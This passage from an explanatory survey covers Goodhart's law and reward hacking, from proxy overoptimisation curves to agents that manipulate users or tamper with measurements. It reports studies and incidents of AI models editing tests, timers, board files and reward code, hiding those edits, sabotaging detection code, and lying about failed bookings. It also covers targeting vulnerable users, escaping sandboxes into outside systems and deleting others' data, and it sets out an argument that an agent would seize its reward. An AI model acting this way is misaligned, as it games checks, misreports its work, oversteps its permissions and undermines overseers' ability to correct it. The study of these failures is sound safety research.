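Training might never find such a model, since other solutions also score well. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models that learned from human preferences and found little sign of heavy tails. They also searched directly for text that one of the models would overrate. Using that text 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by about 0.02 at a divergence of over 13, which is a very small gain for so much divergence. But they warn that heavy tails are common in real-world data, and this matters more for measured signals than for the reward models they tested. For example, profit can include one unusually large sale, and a broken step counter can record a million steps. Limiting the reward removes the problem they describe, as the toothbrushing agent's cap of 180 seconds does.

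*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds a benign case, in which the goal has the heavier tail and optimisation keeps helping. Many of these proofs assume that the gap is independent of the goal, which is rarely realistic. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption. When the goal and the gap both have light tails, dependence does not change the kind of effect. For a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed gap, the paper constructs a case in which more optimisation lowers the true value.

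### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Large errors are only one way a measure can stop tracking a goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which require different remedies.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the selection effect from the first calculation. If an agent tries 100 bedtime routines and keeps the one with the most recorded sleep, the winning score comes partly from a good routine and partly from lucky measurement error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest form to beat, because a designer can discount each reading for its likely error. If all readings are equally noisy, discounting leaves the ranking unchanged and recovers none of the lost 0.74, but it helps when some readings are noisier than others. Suppose routine A reads 3 after two nights, with an error variance of 3, and routine B reads 2 after eighteen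 nights, with an error variance of one third. If true values have a variance of 1, the discounted estimates are 3 × ¼ = 0.75 for A and 2 × ¾ = 1.5 for B, so the designer should choose B.

In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Among people who sleep five to eight hours, more sleep may go with better health, and a straight line may fit the data well. An agent that follows that line will recommend eleven hours, although one health score, from Lee and colleagues, treats sleep beyond nine hours as a growing risk. The device can also fail at the extremes. A band that counts lying still as sleep may be accurate for someone who spends seven hours in bed but badly wrong for someone who spends eleven hours there on the agent's advice.

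Step counts illustrate the *causal* form. Steps and health are correlated both because walking improves health and because healthy people find it easier to walk. An agent that gets people to walk more can improve their health only through the first effect. The problem with the farewells of Meta's chatbot was similar, because satisfied users had caused both the goodbyes and the hearts. In the extreme case, someone raises the step count without walking, for instance by shaking the wristband while watching television.

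*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another party with a stake in the result. If a company knows that thumbs-up ratings shape a chatbot, it can pay people to approve every answer that recommends its products. Manheim and Garrabrant include in this category the "cobra effect", named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. The chemical plants that made extra waste gas to earn credits for destroying it did the same thing. More careful measurement won't prevent this form, because the other party adapts to each new measure.

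### Goals that the reward leaves out

A perfectly accurate measure can still do harm if it covers only part of what people want. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with limited resources and several desirable attributes, only some of which count towards the agent's reward.

In their main example, a content recommender affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being. The designer's true utility is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The reward counts only revenue and engagement quality. The training run below uses starting values chosen here for illustration.

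| | Start | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and engagement quality, each | 1 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Diversity and well-being, each | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Reward (first two attributes) | 2 | 10 | 14.1 |
| True utility (all four) | 16 | 20 | 14.1 |

The reward rises throughout, while true utility rises and then falls below its starting value. This happens because the return on each unit of resource, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call *sensitivity*, changes as the agent moves resources. In this example, an attribute with value *s* has a sensitivity of 1/(2*s*). At the start, a unit of resource adds 0.5 to revenue but only 0.07 to diversity, so moving it from diversity to revenue raises true utility. At the midpoint, all four sensitivities equal 0.1. Beyond it, each move lowers true utility, but the agent continues because diversity and well-being don't appear in its reward.

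Their first theorem states that if the agent settles on a final state, every omitted attribute that competes for the same resources ends at its lowest possible value. That value may be tolerable. Losses can grow without limit only if the omitted attribute can fall far enough and any large change to the world eventually becomes either impossible or undesirable. The second condition holds if every attribute has diminishing returns and a constraint keeps tightening.

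The damage therefore depends on what the agent can trade away to raise its reward. An agent rewarded for steps can take a lot of time from sleep, work or friends. If the agent can't affect the omitted attributes, it is safe to raise a reward that correctly values the remaining ones. The 83 limits on the cooling controller's settings and readings partly served this purpose by preventing it from saving energy in ways that reduced comfort or wore out equipment.

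### When raising one reward can never lower another

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines what it would take for a simplified reward to be safe however hard an agent optimises it. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Two rewards are *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, raising either reward can never lower the other.

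In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot simply cleans or skips each room. It may score two outcomes equally when the owner prefers one, but it never ranks the worse outcome higher.

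This result no longer holds if policies can act randomly. Suppose one policy always cleans only the kitchen, while another flips a coin and cleans the attic on heads and nothing on tails. The reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom gives the first policy 0 and the second 0.5 on average. Their values to the owner are 1 and 0.5, so the reward ranks the two policies in the opposite order from the owner.

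Skalse and colleagues proved that when an agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't remove the problem. For any finite list of policies, at least one pair of rewards is unhackable without meeting either condition, but modern training adjusts probabilities continuously rather than choosing from a short list.

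The theorem shows that a harmful improvement exists somewhere, but not that training will find it or that the harm will be large. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Their definition also counts cases that are no cause for concern, such as a dishwashing robot that fails to discover a low-scoring policy which would happen to solve climate change. But the theorem does mean that a simplified reward cannot be made safe by its form alone.

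### Correlation under ordinary behaviour

Designers often choose a proxy by picturing some ordinary behaviour, the *base policy*, and picking a quantity that correlates with the goal under that behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore defines a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if an agent trained on the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy.

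A correlation gives weight to situations according to how often they occur. Situations that almost never occur under the base policy barely affect it, so the proxy can be wildly wrong there and still have a high *r*. Training is drawn to exactly those situations if they score well. The resulting guarantee has to include a term for how far the agent has moved:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

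Both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations. χ² (chi-squared) is the average ratio of how often the trained agent does something to how often the base policy does it, minus 1. The average is weighted by how often the agent does each thing. If a behaviour makes up 0.1% of what the base policy does and 50% of what the agent does, its ratio is 500 and it adds 0.5 × 500 = 250 to the average.

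If the correlation *r* is 0.8 and an agent has a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, its true gain is at least (1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5. If further training raises the proxy gain to 1.1 and χ² to 4, the lower bound falls to (1.1 − 1.2) / 0.8 = −0.125. The true reward may still have improved, but the correlation no longer guarantees it. The formula also requires an estimate of *r*, so somebody must have measured the target itself, at least under ordinary behaviour. The formula has since become the basis for training penalties.

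### Traffic, insulin and larger networks

A proxy stops tracking the goal in the traffic simulator in Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). An agent controls a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. The goal is a short average commute, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small neural networks merged and slowed the traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp and never merged.

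If 20 cars are travelling on a highway at 60 kilometres an hour and a merging car slows everyone to 50, the average speed is 50. If the merging car stays on the ramp instead, the average is (20 × 60 + 0) / 21, or about 57. The proxy, average speed, is higher even though one car never finishes its trip. Human drivers hardly ever park on a ramp, so this failure did not show up in ordinary traffic.

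Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards in four simulators, covering traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose and a video game. In five cases, agents with more capacity did worse on the true reward. In four of those five, the drop was sudden because behaviour changed at some network size, so the earlier trend would not have predicted it. In the other four cases, more capacity did not lower the true reward. Better players of the video game, for example, scored higher on both the proxy and the true reward. Most of the nine proxies correlated positively with the true reward, even among the trained agents.

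One of the five failures depends on whose goal counts. In the glucose simulator, the proxy was the patient's health risk, and the "true" reward was the cost of treatment to a patient with little money. Larger networks lowered the risk further but used so much insulin that the total cost rose. A patient who cared only about health would have considered this a success.

Laidlaw and colleagues swapped the two roles, so the proxy prioritised the cost of insulin and the true reward was health. They also reran other simulators and added a chatbot and a small tomato-watering game. The table shows the median true reward over five runs. Each row has its own scale, and higher is better.

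| Task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | not tested |
| Tomato game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

In every row, the agent trained on the proxy did worse than the policy it was supposed to improve on. For the chatbot, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train on it directly because they found that enough optimisation could lead to reward hacking with that model too.

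These results come from proxies that researchers picked because they expected them to fail, so the results don't show how often an ordinary proxy fails. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* covers a wider range of environments and reward functions and finds that the true reward often rises at first and falls after a critical point.

### Curves of overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues measured where that point lies for language models. Human ratings are too expensive to collect at every step, so the researchers replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The gold model compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the results. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

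They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, *best-of-n*, generates *n* answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, which moves the output by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. With *d* as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. Some calculus shows what these curves imply. The best-of-n score peaks at d = α / 2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy score kept rising beyond the peak, as it did with version 12 of CharacterFlywheel. Gao and colleagues had fitted the best-of-n curve to data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results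 for up to 60,000.

The first calculation in this section can't explain the fall after the peak, because with independent normal error the gold score should rise for as long as the proxy score does. Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall that grows in step with the proxy score mainly to regressional Goodhart, and the eventual decline to extremal Goodhart, since the answers become less and less like the proxy's training data. Larger proxies and more training data both raised the gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance.

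Larger chatbots gained less from optimisation, but they didn't overoptimise more, and their scores peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that more capable agents did more damage. However, Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes of chatbot, and both began as competent writers, whereas Pan and colleagues' agents learned from scratch and could develop a wider range of behaviour. Capability may matter mainly because it lets an agent reach situations that a weaker one can't. Gao and colleagues also expected that their curves wouldn't hold for models able to manipulate the reward deliberately, which theirs were too weak to do.

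Later work has mostly confirmed the shape of the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, although a quadratic curve in *d* fitted about as well. The decline therefore doesn't depend on having a separate reward model.

A result from 2026 adds the amount of data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat training as a choice among normally distributed options with the help of noisy comparisons, much like the choice among health coaches. They proved that

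true gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread in true quality, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. For a perfectly informed choice among 100 options, K is 3.6 and the limit is 2.69σ, slightly above the 2.51 in the first calculation.

The smaller of K and the logarithm of the number of comparisons sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the data contain too little information to justify increasing K further, and extra optimisation can only exploit the proxy's mistakes. Ten times as many comparisons justify increasing K by at most about 2.3. If gains followed this rule exactly, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise them by only about 40%.

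Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable score, log M explained 99.0%, and M itself explained 57.1%. With noisy comparisons, log M did slightly better than the square root for that proxy. The results are therefore strong evidence that extra data helps very slowly, but weak evidence for the square root in particular. The researchers selected among existing answers and did not train a model or ask people.

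The true reward does not always rise before it falls. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained with a reward for surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed around zero. Every surface feature moved in the intended direction, and there was no later collapse in the true reward to alert anyone to the problem.

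### When a proxy is safe enough

Raising a proxy without limit can be safe, for example when its errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, but designers can seldom count on such conditions. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes provably causes a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour stays safe. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable results, so the practical question is how far designers can safely optimise a given proxy.

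Moderate optimisation often gives much of the benefit. When measurement error is normal, the highest-scoring of 10 health coaches has a true value of 1.09, which is 40% of what choosing from 10,000 would give. When the errors are rare glitches, choosing from 10 gains 1.52, while choosing from 10,000 gains nothing. A designer who doesn't know how large the rare errors are therefore has good reason to stop early.

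The cooling controller is about as favourable a case as a real system offers. Its meter recorded almost exactly the quantity the owners wanted to reduce, and limits protected much of what the meter did not measure. Even so, choosing settings by their *predicted* energy use favours settings whose energy use the networks underestimate, though the meter soon revealed any mistakes. A chatbot trained on heart reactions is a less favourable case, because the reactions cover a small part of what users need and nothing later corrects the signal.

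For most signals, designers need a second measure of the target that is not used in training, such as a clinic's fitness test for an agent rewarded for its users' step counts. They can stop training when the second measure levels off, provided they check often enough to catch a sudden drop. They also have to use it sparingly. If they save 100 versions of the agent during training and release the one with the best clinic result, they are again choosing the highest of 100 noisy readings, and that result will overstate how fit its users are.

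## Agents that change the user or the measurement instead of the outcome

A health agent can change the person it advises or the equipment that records the results, because both are part of the world it acts in. Suppose an agent earns one point for every 1,000 steps that a user's recorded daily average rises above its starting level of 6,000. The table shows one way to earn two points by improving the user's fitness and five ways to earn them without doing so.

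| What changes | How the agent earns two points |
|---|---|
| The user's fitness | The user adds a brisk 2,000-step walk to each day |
| The user's behaviour | Constant reminders get the user to walk 2,000 extra steps on an injured knee |
| The user's wishes | The agent persuades a keen swimmer that only steps count, and the user gives up the pool for a 2,000-step stroll |
| The device | The agent raises the band's sensitivity, so that it counts 8,000 steps when the user walks 6,000 |
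| The record | The agent adds 2,000 steps a day to the log |
| The reward rule | The user walks 200 extra steps, and the agent changes the rule to pay ten points per thousand |

The training algorithm receives the same number in all six cases and reinforces whatever behavior preceded it. A designer can withhold the technical access an agent needs to interfere with the device, the record or the rule. But an agent can change what users do and want through conversation alone, and a health coach can't do its job without talking to users.

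### Making users easier to predict

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by learning to predict better or by making its readers more predictable, for instance by showing inflammatory articles that drive moderate readers away. They call a change that a system causes in its own inputs *auto-induced distributional shift*.

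A reward that covers only the next click might prevent this, because the benefit of changing a reader comes later. Krueger and colleagues tested this idea with a game in which a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting adds half a point to the current turn's score but takes a full point from the next turn's. A program that learns only from the current turn should therefore defect, and cooperation would be a sign that it had learned to give up points now to improve its later turns.

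Basic learning programs almost always defected. The researchers then trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large groups trained with this selection often learned to cooperate, although each copy still learned only from the current turn. Copies that cooperated benefited from their own earlier moves, so they scored higher and survived. Q-learning, a common algorithm, kept cooperating in three of five runs even without selection.

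Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which showing an article increased interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article visited less. Selection raised accuracy sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. They built these effects on readers into the simulation, so the experiment is evidence that selection can exploit the effects, but it doesn't measure how strong they are in real life. Rotating the programs among copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own changes, worked in the game but not in the news service.

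Companies add a similar layer of selection when they run A/B tests and keep the version with the best results. Even a coach that learns only from the next half hour's steps could come to manipulate its users if the company keeps choosing whichever version has the highest step counts after a month.

### Whose preferences should count

A recommender that drives readers away has clearly failed them, but it is less clear whether an agent has failed someone when it changes what they want and they are then sincerely satisfied.

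*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) represents a person as having several possible sets of preferences, each with its own scores for the agent's actions. A rule for combining those scores creates an *incentive for influence* if every policy that does best under the rule makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the agent had done nothing.

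In their main example, an agent can show Bob conspiracy videos, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his ordinary views. Ordinary Bob scores each showing at −100 and converted Bob scores it at +100. Let doing nothing score 0. If the agent shows the videos at each of *n* steps, and each step counts as Bob sees it at the time, the total is

−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2)

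Converting Bob is therefore worthwhile for the agent from the third step on, and its total reward over ten steps is 800. A recommender trained on clicks is rewarded in roughly this way. If only Bob's final opinion counts, as when a user rates a finished conversation, the total over ten steps is 1,000, and converting him is worthwhile even over a single step. If only his original opinion counts, the total over ten steps is −1,000, so the agent leaves him alone.

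Relying on the user's original opinion causes other problems. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the agent arrives, the agent keeps showing them to him and steers him back to them if he starts to doubt. Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An agent that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules and found that each one either encourages questionable influence or leaves the agent very little it can do.

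| Preferences that score each step | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person holds at that moment | Rewards creating preferences that are easier to satisfy |
| Those the person holds at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Those the person held at the start | Can lock people into old views or into a life they come to hate |
| Those the person would have developed without the agent | Gives up on helping people improve on that path, and can still encourage influence |
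| Those of the moment, with a ban on influencing preferences | May leave the agent with almost no permitted action |
| Those of the moment, looking only one step ahead | Still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait, and makes the agent less capable |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| All possible sets, none of which may rate the agent's plan below doing nothing | Often only doing nothing passes |

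The scores also don't show whether an agent's influence is good or bad. A new runner might rate each run at −100 at first and +100 once fit. Most people would call an agent that gets this person running a good coach, but it produces the same scores as the agent that converted Bob. Somebody has to judge which changes are legitimate in any design where users steer the reward, including the one Silver and Sutton propose.

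### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether harmful influence emerges in training. The experiments started with a small version of Llama 3 that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its responses. Each round of training made responses with a thumbs-up more likely and responses with a thumbs-down less likely. The updated model then talked to more simulated users.

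| Situation | What users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem, such as a drug habit | Support for what they wanted to do | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Hearing nothing about the failure | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Deciding whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Advice followed by a pleasant experience | To leave out the risks and nudge them towards it |
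| Asking political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed it too. Rewarding longer conversations of up to ten turns, which might encourage more elaborate manipulation, did not significantly increase the harm, but that training was unstable.

In those runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for conversations about personal problems, so the researchers repeated that task with a mixture of users. Background notes described some users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. Only the vulnerable group rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when this group made up 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harm when talking to them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It still singled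 them out when the notes did not describe them as gullible.

Such targeting is hard to spot. If 2% of conversations are with vulnerable users, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none of them. The chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. In one, they mixed in ordinary safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so it looked safer than it was.

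Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to discourage users from booking, for example by mentioning bad weather in New York. In the tasks on personal problems and politics, the filtering model recognised harm well, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

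When the researchers had one of the trained chatbots write out its private reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. The researchers call this *motivated reasoning*, after people's habit of finding reasons for what they already want to do.

### Winning sales, votes and engagement

The models in Vending-Bench lied to suppliers without any training on their bank balance. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models on commercial and political success. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different personalities commented on both and chose one. Training then made the more popular message more likely. In the version below, the model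 also learned to predict the audience's comments.

| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | Misleading or false messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

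The false claims were often small. One pitch described a watch case as silicone although the product description never mentioned the material, and one post raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80. The models made these claims even though they were instructed to stay truthful. Populist campaign language and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also increased.

The figures in El and Zou's abstract overstate the link between success and deception. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14% is also a relative increase, from 2.3% of pitches to 2.6%. In their table, Qwen's pitches became more misleading while winning almost no additional customers, and Llama's posts became more popular and less false. Training for approval usually increased deception, but El and Zou did not test whether the false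 claims persuaded the audience.

One model, the trained Llama, was also tested on people. In 925 comparisons, they chose its product description over the untrained Llama's 56.2% of the time, close to the 55.9% for simulated customers.

### Evidence from real people

Simulated users can show how a given pattern of approval affects an agent in training, but not how common that pattern is among real users, because Williams and colleagues wrote it into their simulation. No public study appears to have repeated either training experiment with feedback from real users. Williams and colleagues note that this would be costly and, for topics such as drug use, possibly unethical.

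The closest human evidence comes from paid evaluators. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on rewards based on human preferences, then asked people to check the models' answers under time pressure. Training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming tasks. The model usually has no information about an individual evaluator's weaknesses, so it can learn only tricks that work on most evaluators. A chatbot that talks to the same person every day can learn which tricks work on that person.

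Deployed chatbots provide weaker evidence. The GPT-4o update that made the model flattering is consistent with the pattern, though OpenAI had changed several things at once. Rewarding heart reactions at Meta produced needless goodbyes, not anything as harmful as encouraging drug use. But Meta's team published averages over large groups of users, which would hide harm to 2% of them.

### Delusion boxes and altered rules

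An agent with access to the measuring equipment can raise its reward without influencing the user. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a hypothetical "delusion box", a device that sits between the world and an agent's sensors and lets the agent choose what it observes. On a fitness band, such a box could report 30,000 steps a day however little the wearer walked.

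"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" analyses four kinds of idealised agent, each with access to a "delusion box" that lets it alter what it observes. An agent that maximises reward uses the box to give itself the highest possible reward, and then cares only about surviving. Agents that seek a fixed goal or accurate predictions also use the box, since it can display the goal or something perfectly predictable. An agent that seeks new knowledge has no use for the box, because the box contains only what the agent put there.

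*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses causal diagrams to trace how an agent's decisions affect its reward. It distinguishes changing the reward rule from changing the information that goes into it. Suppose the rule pays one point per thousand recorded steps and the user walks 6,000. The agent could earn more by encouraging the user to walk further, by changing the rule to pay two points per thousand steps, or by adding false steps to the record. The second plan changes the rule, and the third changes the information.

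| Plan | Reward under whatever rule applies afterwards | Reward under today's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Leave everything alone | 6 | 6 |
| Change the rule to pay ten points per thousand | 60 | 6 |
| Add 24,000 false steps to the log | 30 | 30 |

An agent that judges its plans by its current reward rule gains nothing from rewriting that rule. However, the rule still rewards false steps in the log as much as real ones. To remove the incentive to fake steps, designers would have to base the reward on the agent's best estimate of how far the user really walked, not on the log. Judging plans by the current rule can also give the agent a reason to stop its designers from correcting that rule.

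### Tampering by language models

Most real examples come from programming tasks, because the tests, files and scoring code are often on the same computer as the agent's work. In 2025 the testing organisation METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model, asked to make a program run faster, had altered the timing so that the program only appeared fast. METR found reward hacking in about 30% of o3's runs on a set of research tasks but in less than 1% on a set of software tasks. It suggested that the rate might be higher on the research tasks because the model could see their scoring code.

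Models have tampered with records too. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against an engine they couldn't beat. Winning was a goal in the prompt, not a training reward. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly, and in 88% of its runs it interfered with the game's environment, for example by editing the file that stored the board. An older model, o1-preview, attempted something similar in 36% of runs.

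Models have changed the reward rule itself much less often. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a series of tasks it could game, starting with flattery and moving on to more serious cheating. They then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. The model rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those 45 it also changed tests that might have exposed the edit. A model without the earlier training did not rewrite the code in any of 100,000 trials.

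*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues), published by Anthropic in November 2025, used more realistic training. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where such cheating was possible. The model learned to pass tests without solving the problems. At about the same time, it began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases.

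Standard safety training made this model behave well in ordinary chats but not in many tasks where it acted as an agent. Telling it during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, though it kept cheating. The model may therefore have learned something general about what sort of system it was, as well as a way to pass tests. The documents made it easier for the model to discover how to cheat, so we can't tell from this study how often ordinary training leads to the same result.

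More serious incidents followed in 2026. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing. Anthropic blames both its own operational security and the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

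### How often current agents cheat

The broadest current comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports how often 20 models cheat while completing ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table shows results for eight of the models.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
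| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it interferes with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was using.

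The wide range suggests that developers can greatly reduce cheating through training. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar view from different tests. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time, but more capable models did not cheat more. When a configuration error made a task impossible, one model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own systems. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they did not reliably admit it and described it as wrong less than half the time.

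A model's cheating rate also depends heavily on its circumstances. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. The habit also carried over to a new problem, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen no earlier work. A low cheating rate for an agent working alone may therefore not predict a low rate for the same model in a team.

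The rates also depend on how well researchers detect cheating. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) points out that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable. Efroni therefore plants known loopholes in the tasks so that software can record when an agent uses one. This reliably detects the use of planted loopholes, but not of others that the agent finds.

Reports from everyday use are even harder to interpret. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model classified 217 of them as reward hacking, 87 as faking a metric and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the complaints, and the counts can't be turned into rates because the total number of tasks the agents did is unknown.

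### Predictions about more capable agents

Researchers have seen models alter clocks, game records and scoring code, mostly in tests. They have predicted, but not reported, an agent that takes lasting control of its own reward and defends it against people.

*Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently capable agent could learn to change the measurement instead of the outcome. If an agent is rewarded for steps, the walking and the number in the log normally agree, so the agent can't tell from its data which one determines its reward. It could find out by changing the log once. If the reward follows the log, the agent does best by controlling the log and preventing anyone from correcting it. The argument assumes, among other things, that the agent plans rationally to obtain reward, can work out such a test and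 has actions available that would succeed. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raises a related objection to Silver and Sutton's proposal.

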